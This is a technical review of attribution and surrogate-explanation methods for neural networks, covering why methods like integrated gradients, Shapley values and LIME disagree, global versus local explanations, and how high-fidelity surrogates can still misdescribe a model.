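Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores to any two networks with the same outputs on all inputs. Integrated gradients meet this requirement, but DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the output score backwards through the layers, do not. The requirement is reasonable if the scores are meant to describe a network's behaviour, but it prevents them from distinguishing two such networks that compute their outputs in different ways.

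Integrated gradients and Shapley values both have uniqueness proofs, yet they can disagree. Take Network B, which returns the smaller of its two inputs, at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller input all along the line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give 1/2 to each input, because they switch the inputs one at a time and average over both orders, and the output rises only at the second switch. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

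The two proofs start from different requirements, so they don't contradict each other. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. It proves four new results, each showing that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

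### Why correct calculations disagree

The table gives the scores for x1 and x2 in network A, using (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one. The network's output is 1 at the first input and 0.7 at the second.

| Method | Where it evaluates the network | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (0.9, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | At the input, and with one feature removed | 1 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.7 |
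| Shapley values | At every combination of present and absent features | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.35 |
| Gradient | Infinitely close to the input | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | Along the line from the baseline to the input | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.37 and 0.33 |

All of these numbers are correct. At (1, 1), the output depends on both inputs being present. Occlusion measures how much the output drops when one input is removed, and removing either one eliminates the whole output. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the output between the two inputs. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in an input. It matches occlusion at (1, 1) only by coincidence, since the two methods give different scores at (0.9, 0.8).

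A single score per feature cannot fully describe an interaction. To predict the effect of every possible removal at (1, 1), x1 and x2 would each need a score of 1, and the two scores would also have to sum to 1, which is impossible. Occlusion scores correctly predict the effect of removing either input alone but not both together, while integrated gradients correctly predict only the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, which include occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients, can predict the effect of removing any set of features only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

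Their experiments show the same trade-off in larger networks. They deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, starting with those that each method scored highest. The pixels chosen by occlusion affected the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions, those chosen by integrated gradients had more effect. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same scores because the network was close to linear.

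### Local explanations as function approximation

LIME openly fits a simpler model to the network, whereas a gradient seems to be a different kind of object. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods can be written as solutions to the same problem:

minimise over g in G: average over ξ of loss(f, g, x, ξ)

In this formula, x is the input, ξ is a random change to it, and G is the class of permitted explanations. For all eight methods, G consists of linear models. The methods differ only in how they change the input and how they measure the error:

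- LIME and Kernel SHAP remove random sets of features and minimise the squared error. They differ in how they weight the sets.
- Occlusion removes one feature at a time and also uses squared error.
- The plain gradient comes from adding random noise to the input, matching the slopes of f and g instead of their outputs, and letting the noise shrink to zero. If the noise doesn't shrink, the result is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
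- Integrated gradients multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1, which gives points on the line from a zero baseline, and match slopes.

Some methods fit this template less well than others. To include occlusion, Han and colleagues have the linear model predict the drop in output after part of the input is removed, rather than the output. They also point out that LIME's surrogate takes ones and zeros, so it is not a true approximation of a network that takes continuous inputs. Some methods, including DeepLIFT, don't fit the template at all. Still, the template gives a convincing reason why explanations of the same prediction disagree: they approximate the network on different sets of inputs, or measure the error differently.

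It also leads to a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in G can achieve over all possible inputs. The theorem states that if any explanation g* has an error of at most ε throughout one neighbourhood of an input, then its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d(f, G).

The proof uses the input where g* has its largest error. That error is at least d(f, G), because no model in G has a smaller worst-case error. The second neighbourhood is the line from the original input to this worst point.

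For example, suppose Network A's inputs can be any numbers between 0 and 1, G contains all linear formulas with a constant, and the error is the absolute difference. The formula with the smallest worst-case error is again −0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. Its error never exceeds 0.25, so d(f, G) is 0.25. The gradient at (1, 1) gives the formula x1 + x2 − 1, which matches the network exactly wherever the inputs add up to at least 1. But at (0, 0) it gives −1 and the network gives 0, an error of 1.

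The theorem doesn't show that local explanations are usually poor. The second neighbourhood may include inputs that never occur in practice, and when the network itself belongs to G, d(f, G) is 0 and the theorem rules nothing out. But the accuracy of a local explanation, like the fidelity of a global surrogate, means little unless we state the set of inputs over which it is measured.

The results of tests of explanations also depend on how the tests alter inputs. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method scored as least important. If a method is good, altering these features should hardly change the output. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added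 instead. Each version of the test favoured the methods that altered inputs in a similar way.

### Replacing the linear model

If a linear model fits the neighbourhood badly, one remedy is a more flexible surrogate. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured how the fit of local surrogates changes as networks get deeper. For networks with three or more hidden layers, the R² of linear LIME on the neighbourhood often fell below 0.2. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough region around almost any input, so a poor linear fit means the neighbourhood extends beyond that region.

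Their alternative starts with an ordinary decision tree fitted to the altered copies and turns it into a trainable tree with smooth splits, like Frosst and Hinton's. They compared the three surrogates on networks with four hidden layers, trained on eight data sets. These are the R² values for five of them:

| Data set | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
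| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural decision tree had the highest fidelity of the three on every data set except Ames house prices. The linear fits ranged from poor to good even though all the networks had four hidden layers, so depth alone does not determine how well a linear explanation fits. Fidelity also depends on how LIME samples the altered copies. GLIME, a variant that keeps the linear model but samples differently, scored 0.825 on breast cancer and 0.913 on Ames house prices, better than the neural decision tree on both.

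*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which changes both LIME's sampling and its surrogate. HF-LIME draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a sum of hinge functions, each flat on one side of a threshold and linear with a slope on the other. Across five data sets, three types of model and six neighbourhood widths, its average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that uses the same kind of sampling but fits a linear model, already reduced the error by 47%.

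For neural networks, HF-LIME's non-linear surrogate was sometimes very little better than LEMON's linear one. At LIME's default neighbourhood width, the average error over the five data sets was about 0.57 for LIME, 0.25 for LEMON and 0.24 for HF-LIME. On breast cancer data, HF-LIME did worse than LEMON. The test samples came from the same ball-shaped neighbourhood used to fit LEMON and HF-LIME, which put LIME at a disadvantage.

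More flexible surrogates are harder to read. A linear explanation has one weight per feature, while a hinge model can have several terms for the same feature, each with its own threshold, and can also include products of terms. Shrestha and colleagues consider their model about as interpretable as a linear one, though they warn that quadratic surrogates may be less so. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that a reader can still follow one path through their neural decision tree, but with smooth splits every leaf contributes to the prediction, so one path is only part of the calculation. Neither group tested whether people could follow the new surrogates. The explanations were also less stable on some data. For handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations of the same input fell from 0.980 with a linear model to 0.816 with the tree, where 1 means identical relative scores.

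Both methods can condense their surrogate into one score per feature, which makes the explanation short again. But this discards the thresholds and combinations that improved the fit, and the reported fidelity describes the full surrogate, not the scores the reader sees.

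## What does each kind of explanation show that the other misses?

A bank checking a loan model before use needs to know how the model treats applicants in general, which a global surrogate seems well suited to show. The bank may also be looking for a fault that affects one application in a hundred, which a surrogate can easily leave out if it is a short summary of the whole model.

### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

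*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) puts global and local surrogates on a single scale. It characterises a surrogate by its complexity, fidelity and coverage, which is the size of the input region the surrogate has to describe. If complexity stays fixed, shrinking the region generally raises fidelity, because a simple model has less behaviour to imitate, but the explanation then applies to fewer inputs.

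Network A, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), shows the trade-off. The surrogate in each row of the table is a weighted sum of the two inputs plus a constant, fitted by least squares to inputs spread evenly over the region.

| Range of both inputs | Share of all inputs covered | Weight on each input | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 56% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

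The weights double as the region shrinks, and each is correct for its region. Raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.05 on average over all inputs, but by 0.1 near (1, 1).

In one of Poyiadzi and colleagues' examples, a decision tree of depth five with seven leaves matched a model's answers at 92% of the points on a grid covering all the inputs. They argue that in a well-chosen smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a simpler tree could reach the same 92%.

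A feature's weight can even change sign with the size of the region the surrogate is fitted to. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then explained one prediction with linear models fitted to circles of different sizes around it. The first feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones. Two people explaining the same prediction could therefore give opposite accounts of that feature because they chose different radii. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend fitting surrogates at many radii and comparing the weights, which seems wise given that nobody has a general rule for choosing the radius.

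### One decision or the whole system

To contest a decision, it helps to know which facts were enough to determine it. A local sufficient reason is a set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose values could be changed to alter the output.

When network A has binary inputs, either x1 = 0 or x2 = 0 alone guarantees an output of 0 at (0, 0), so both inputs have to change to get an output of 1. At (0, 1), only x1 has to change. A rejected applicant would want to know which of these situations they were in.

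A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. For network A, it must contain both x1 and x2. The bank can learn from this that each feature matters for some inputs, but a particular applicant can't learn from it what to change.

Global reasons can show that a feature never matters, which no explanation of a single decision can do. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, and that any feature outside it is redundant for all inputs. If gender is outside this set of features, changing only an applicant's gender never changes the decision. But a correlated feature could still carry some of the same information.

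Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that this requirement is so strict that the set often includes nearly every feature. They study a looser version, in which the features in the set keep their values from a randomly picked input and the rest are redrawn. The probability that the output stays the same, averaged over all inputs, must reach a chosen threshold. For network A, with the four binary inputs equally common, this probability is 62.5% if neither feature is kept, 75% if one is kept and 100% if both are. With a threshold of 75%, either feature is enough on its own, so the minimal set is no longer unique.

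### What explanations cost to compute

The 2024 paper proves that the smallest sufficient reason is easier to find for a single decision than for the whole model if the model is linear, but not if it is a decision tree or a neural network.

| Model | Smallest reason for one prediction | Smallest reason for all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
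| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the running time grows fairly slowly with the size of the model. No known method is fast in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still.

In a linear model, each feature's weight and value give its exact contribution to one prediction, so it is easy to pick the features that determine that prediction. But when the reason has to hold for all inputs, there is no single set of feature values to use.

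For trees and networks, the important factor is the number of candidate sets. A simple method starts with all the features and drops any that are unnecessary. If the reason has to hold for all inputs, the order of dropping doesn't affect the final set. For one prediction it can, and the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Even checking one set is coNP-complete for a neural network. But with a verification tool, which can prove a property of a network for all inputs, the global search needs only about one check per feature.

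The gap between global and local reasons is wider in the looser, probabilistic version. On a fixed data set, finding a minimal global reason takes polynomial time, even for a neural network, while finding a minimal local one is NP-hard. The search by dropping features works globally because keeping an extra feature never lowers the average probability, though it can lower the probability for a single prediction. For example, network A outputs 0 at (0, 1). If neither input is kept, it outputs 0 in three quarters of cases, but keeping x2 = 1 reduces this to half.

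Global explanations are not always easier to compute than local ones. The 2024 paper found no difference in difficulty between them for neural networks when the task is to count how many inputs preserve an output. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) examines local and global Shapley values and proves several variants intractable for a wide range of neural networks. These are worst-case results for exact answers. Methods such as LIME avoid exact computation by sampling, but they don't guarantee an exact answer and still have to run the model many times.

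### Using a small language model to explain a large one

Those runs are expensive when the model is a large language model behind a paid service. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that 50 LIME explanations of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 1,000 runs each, would cost over $100. They instead compute the explanation on a small, cheap language model and apply it to the large one. Different language models often behave alike on similar inputs, but not always, so they screen the small model in two steps:

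1. Once per task, they compare explanations from the two models on up to 50 inputs. Fidelity here means how often an explanation's linear model predicts the large model's output on altered inputs. The small model passes if a statistical test shows that its explanations have at least 90% of the fidelity of the large model's own.
2. For each new input, they check that both models give the same answer. If they don't, the explanation has to come from the large model.

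In tests with 12 language models, explanations from small models had over 90% of the fidelity of the large models' own explanations, and the method cut costs by as much as 88.2%. When the first step accepted a small model, it was right 98.9% of the time on average. For LIME, it also rejected 20% to 24% of the small models that would have met the standard.

Liu and colleagues also used the explanations to shorten GPT-4o's prompts by cutting the least important worked examples, while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On high-school chemistry questions, they could cut 41.0% of the examples using a small model's explanations and 49.2% using GPT-4o's own, compared with 29.0% when cutting at random.

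This is good evidence that the explanations help predict behaviour near an input. It is much weaker evidence about how the network computes its outputs, because a small model can reach the same outputs in a different way, as networks A and B do on binary inputs. Liu and colleagues also expect the match to weaken on tasks that need complex reasoning.

### Building a global picture from local explanations

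A bank could also explain many individual decisions and combine the results. SP-LIME, a method from the LIME paper, selects a few predictions for a person to read. It treats features with large weights across many explanations as important, then chooses predictions whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible without repeating each other. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to do this for images, where a patch in one photo has no obvious counterpart in another.

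Researchers who use SHAP usually draw summary plots. *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, includes two common types. A bar chart ranks features by their average absolute SHAP value. A beeswarm plot shows one dot per patient for each feature, positioned by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value.

The bar chart doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose a feature raises the predicted risk by 0.2 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half. Its average SHAP value is 0, which makes it look irrelevant. Its average absolute value is 0.2, which makes it look important but doesn't show that its effects go in opposite directions. A beeswarm plot would show dots on both sides, but it might not show which patients are on each side. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital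 Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease* reports that high values for palliative care and acute respiratory failure went with higher predicted risk, while several other illnesses and administrative variables had mixed effects. It attributes the mixed effects to interactions and correlations between features.

Averages also hide rare effects. A feature that adds 1 to the output for one patient in 200, and nothing for the rest, has an average absolute score of 0.005, so it would rank below a feature that adds 0.01 for everyone. A global surrogate has a similar problem because it fits one simple model to everyone. *Context-Adaptive Inference* uses the term "phantom populations" for cases where a single model fitted to several equally large groups describes an average member who doesn't exist.

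Combining scores from individual inputs can make an irrelevant feature look important. For example, a method called TCAV tests whether a concept such as stripes matters to an image network. It finds a direction in the network's activations that represents the concept, then reports the share of images for which a small step in that direction would raise a class's score, counting a tiny increase as much as a large one.

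Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, tried TCAV on a network that distinguished vertical from horizontal bars with 100% test accuracy. The bars' colour was irrelevant to the answer, yet TCAV marked it as significant in two of the three layers. Their own method, which applies integrated gradients to the concept and averages the size of the effect, gave colour a score close to 0.

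### Finding a rare fault

The best-known fault found through local explanations involves pictures of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an image classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique, on a standard collection of 9,963 photos. Both recognised horses very accurately.

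The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make heatmaps of how much each pixel contributed to an answer. For the deep network, the heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, it highlighted the lower left corner, where a small text tag gave the source of the photo. About one in five horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed.

They then checked this by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's answer but hardly affected the deep network's. Adding a tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". This is stronger evidence than the heatmap because it shows directly that the tag changes the output. Test accuracy could not have revealed the fault, since the test photos came from the same collection and had the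 same tags.

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them, called SpRAy. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps with spectral clustering, a method based on the similarities between pairs.
4. Look for large gaps in the eigenvalues that the clustering produces, which indicate clearly separate groups, and show those groups to a person.

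SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider. In another, it relied on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, with one group for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photos at the edges. In aeroplane photos the padding was usually plain sky blue, and the network had learned to use it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

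A simple average would have hidden these groups. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the heatmaps for ships, the result highlighted only the centre of the image, although individual heatmaps had highlighted sails, bows or wheelhouses. A surrogate built from a fixed list of features would also have missed the source tag unless someone had included tags in the list.

### Predicting and changing the network's answers

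*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared local and global explanations of the same network, which was based on the language model BERT and classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The 173 participants were split between this network and a simpler classifier. They predicted how the model would classify each review, then edited the review to make the model less confident without changing the opinion it expressed. They saw explanations during practice but not in the test.

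The global explanation came from a linear surrogate that agreed with BERT on 88.2% of reviews. Some participants saw its weights as highlights on each review, and others also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each answer.

| Explanation of BERT during practice | Correct guesses | Drop in confidence in the test, in points | Answers changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
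| LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the surrogate | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| Highlights and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation clearly improved people's guesses, but the word list more than doubled their success at changing BERT's answers. The highlights from the surrogate seemed to help too, though that difference could be due to chance. A list of words is easy to reuse on a new review, while with LIME and integrated gradients people have to work out the general pattern from a few examples.

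A person can know which words to change without knowing why they matter. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), all eight participants were confused when shown only the predictive words, and some made up reasons that had no basis in the model's behaviour.

Schrouff and colleagues got almost the opposite result with images. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Average accuracy was 69% with no explanation, 65% with a global explanation and 82% with both global and local explanations.

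Schrouff and colleagues showed people the local explanation for the same picture whose label they had to predict, so it may have revealed part of the answer. Arora and colleagues removed explanations from their test to avoid this. Schrouff and colleagues also note that their task favoured local explanations, since it asked about individual pictures and many of these were unusual. On the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, accuracy rose only from 68% to 74%, which could be due to chance.

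People's preferences are a poor guide to which kind works better. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023), many participants preferred longer, global explanations even when they didn't fully understand them.

The best choice of explanation can also depend on the task, even within a single system. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, each with 30 people, of a tool that recommends research papers. Having both kinds of explanation seemed to help people most when they were working out how to improve their recommendations, but they seemed to spot wrong recommendations more efficiently with the global explanation alone.

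## How can a surrogate match the outputs and still misdescribe the network?

Bastani and colleagues, who developed one of the tree-extraction methods described earlier, justify reading a surrogate as an account of the model by claiming that, if the approximation is good, the tree "mirrors the computation" of the model. In a companion paper, they claim only that problems in the model should show up in the tree too.

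Surrogates sometimes show which features a model relies on. Bastani and colleagues trained random forests to predict whether a patient's breast cancer would return within 24 months, and deliberately included a feature that gives away the answer, the time until the cancer returned. That feature appeared in all ten trees extracted from the forests and was the top test in six.

A similar test with gender gave a less clear result. Ten forests predicted students' grades with gender available as a feature, and seven of the ten extracted trees included it. In the other three cases, changing the gender label still moved the forest's average prediction by 0.11 to 0.32 points out of 20, but a reader of the tree would have concluded that gender played no part. These effects are small, and a short tree has to leave something out. More seriously, a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still omit a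 feature the network depends on heavily.

### When two inputs always agree

Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. Network A, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), then receives only (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Input (x1, x2) | In the data? | Network A | Rule "output x1" | Rule "output x2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
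| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule "output x1" has 100% fidelity on the data, although it ignores x2 and gives the wrong output at (1, 0). The rule "output x2" has the same fidelity but disagrees with it whenever x1 and x2 differ. If 1 means that a loan is approved, someone at (0, 0) who reads the rule "output x1" would expect approval after changing only x1, but the network would still reject them.

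The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If the two inputs are equal in 98% of cases, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each make up 1%, the surrogate "output x1" still has 99% fidelity.

How a method samples inputs affects whether it reveals this problem. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it would run network A on (1, 0) and show that x2 matters. Bastani and colleagues use more realistic samples, which could miss the problem.

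Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) generalize this kind of example in a theorem in *How do I fool you?*. They assume that people judge a model by the features it uses, expecting some to appear and wanting others, such as race, to be absent. They prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading, meaning that it looks acceptable by this standard when the model is not.

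In the proof, x1 is a feature that people want to see, x2 is one they object to, and the two are always equal. The model outputs 1 when x2 is at least 0, but according to the explanation, it outputs 1 when x1 is at least 0. The features are equal, so the explanation matches the model's output on all the data. If x1 and x2 became independent, with each still positive half the time, the explanation and the model would agree only 50% of the time.

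This proves only that such cases exist. A further theorem gives conditions under which they must arise. It adds up three quantities:

- the error of the best readable explanation of the model, with all features allowed
- twice the disagreement between the model and the best acceptable model, one that avoids the objectionable features
- the fidelity lost when an explanation of that acceptable model has to be acceptable too

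A potentially misleading explanation exists if the total is no more than the error readers tolerate. For example, if each of the three basic figures is 1%, the total is 4%, so readers who accept 96% fidelity could be misled. The disagreement in the middle term is small whenever the other features are enough to reconstruct the objectionable ones, as a postcode may be for race.

### Would experts notice?

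Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with law students who had at least some knowledge of bail decisions. The data described about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States, using 37 features for each. Most of the 47 students surveyed wanted race and gender left out, and wanted previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court included.

The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender and ignored the other two. It was a readable set of rules rather than a neural network, so they could also show it to people directly. They randomly assigned 41 of the students to see either the model or one of three explanations of it, and asked each student whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

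| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both court-history features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the court-history features only | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations differed by less than two percentage points in fidelity, but trust ranged from 10% to 88%. The students' written reasons showed that they mainly looked for race and gender. This was a sensible check, but explanations that omitted those features misled them about whether the model used them, despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes.

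Each group had about ten people, so one person could change a percentage by about ten points. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The difference between about 10% and either of those figures is much less likely to be chance, though it comes from one model that the researchers designed to be objectionable.

One remedy is to let people ask questions about the model through an interactive tool. Six students who had not taken part in the main study used a tool that could show, for instance, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model, which is close to the result for students who saw the model itself. But six people are too few to establish much, and the remedy works only if users know what to ask.

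A language model can query a predictive model far more times than a person can. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the predictions of 32 models trained on data from a large stroke trial. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 of these models: a risk factor whose effect was reversed, a group of patients whose predicted risk was too low, or a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary value. GPT-6 Astra could make up any patient and see the prediction, so correlations in the data did not limit what it could test.

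The method found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script written specifically for these flaws found all 24. The method also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance, mostly because the effect existed but was too small to count, and 15% described something they could not find in the model. The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, so it's unclear how well the method would find other kinds.

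GPT-6 Astra also wrote a surrogate for each model. Its surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for simpler surrogates fitted by least squares. But they had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42, so few people could understand one by reading it.

### Testing on changed inputs

Another remedy is to require high fidelity on changed inputs from the start. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, choose the explanation E of a model B that solves

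minimise over E: average over x of [ maximum over δ in Δ of loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)) ]

Here x is an input from the data, δ is a change to it, and Δ is the set of permitted changes, such as small changes to a few features. For each input, the formula uses only the change that produces the largest error.

In the example with equal inputs, let Δ include switching either input between 0 and 1. Switching x2 in (1, 1) gives (1, 0), where the rule "output x1" is wrong by 1. Switching x1 in (0, 0) also gives (1, 0), so the error is the same. The rule's average worst error is therefore 1, although its error on the data is 0. The correct rule, "output 1 only if both inputs are 1", has no error on any of these inputs.

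Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if the average worst error (the score) is at most ε, then changing a single feature by a permitted amount changes the explanation's output and the model's output by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. This holds because the explanation can be wrong by an average of up to ε before the change and up to ε after it. Ordinary fidelity has no such guarantee, as "output x1" shows.

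They tested the method on health, criminal justice and education data where the population changed, for example from one county's patients to another's. After the change, its explanations held up better than those from LIME, SHAP and an earlier rule-based method, and they were at least as good on the original data. When the model was readable enough to compare directly with the explanations, the method's explanations also resembled it more closely.

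*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) takes a similar approach to text. It describes surrogates trained to match a network's outputs on ordinary inputs and on counterfactual ones, in which a concept in the text has changed. Such a surrogate is itself a neural network, so it can predict the effect of a change and still be hard to read.

These methods correct a surrogate's account of which inputs affect the output. They can't distinguish two networks that give the same output for every input, such as network B and its mirror image. They also require someone to choose which changes to test.

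### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate can pass a test on one kind of unfamiliar input and fail on another. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied this in transformers, the type of network used in most language models, in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). Their simplified models were copies of the original with one component simplified, so they shared far more of its computation than an extracted tree would.

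The network's main task was to match brackets by predicting which closing bracket came next. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The network had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head selects the positions it takes information from by comparing the current position's query with each available position's key. Queries and keys are lists of numbers.

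The original network was perfect on familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the attention head in the second layer in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster.
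- They made the head read only the position with the highest score, instead of a weighted mixture of positions.

On familiar arrangements, four directions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which still did almost perfectly. Simplifying the model by clustering produced the same pattern. Someone relying on these simplified models would have expected the network to fail in cases where it succeeds.

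The version that read only the top position had the opposite error. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it would have made the network look more capable than it was.

An analysis of the mistakes suggests that the models with fewer directions failed because they preserved mainly coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. This was usually enough for familiar sequences, but the original network also used finer distinctions that accounted for little of the variation in the keys and queries. A method that keeps whatever varies most can discard a feature that matters only on harder inputs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data might help in some cases, but probably not where the network represents the important feature only weakly.

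The researchers found a similar gap in a four-layer transformer trained to predict the next character of Java code. Its simplified versions matched it less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though they did no worse on Java functions with deeper nesting. Simplification had the largest effects when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on those characters to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for the other languages, even though the researchers counted only cases that the original network got right. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time. They expect that simplifying many together could cause larger errors.

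### Comparing the features as well as the outputs

A surrogate can match a network's outputs while relying on different features, so researchers can also check whether the two models use the same ones. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on how the models reach them. Researchers often estimate internal fidelity by ranking the features by importance in each model and measuring how well the rankings match. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two other tests. One counts how many of the top features the two models share for the same input. The other compares the changes to an input that would alter each model's answer.

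The label "internal" is too strong for tests that can treat both models as black boxes. Their results also depend on the attribution method. At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, network A's Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while those of the rule "output x1" are 1 and 0, so the comparison detects the difference. But if x1 and x2 are always equal, SHAP's averaging over the data gives both models scores of 1/4 and 1/4, because knowing either input reveals the other. The comparison then shows perfect agreement, even though the network uses both inputs and the rule uses only x1.

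Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison between language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Researchers often study a model whose internals are public and hope that what they learn applies to one they can only query. Chlenski and colleagues compared 11 models from four families on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded how strongly each model favoured yes over no, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change. The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

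| Questions included | Agreement on outputs | Agreement on the effects of removing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Across all questions, agreement between models was much higher for the answer than for which sentences mattered. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the words' effects was only 0.168.

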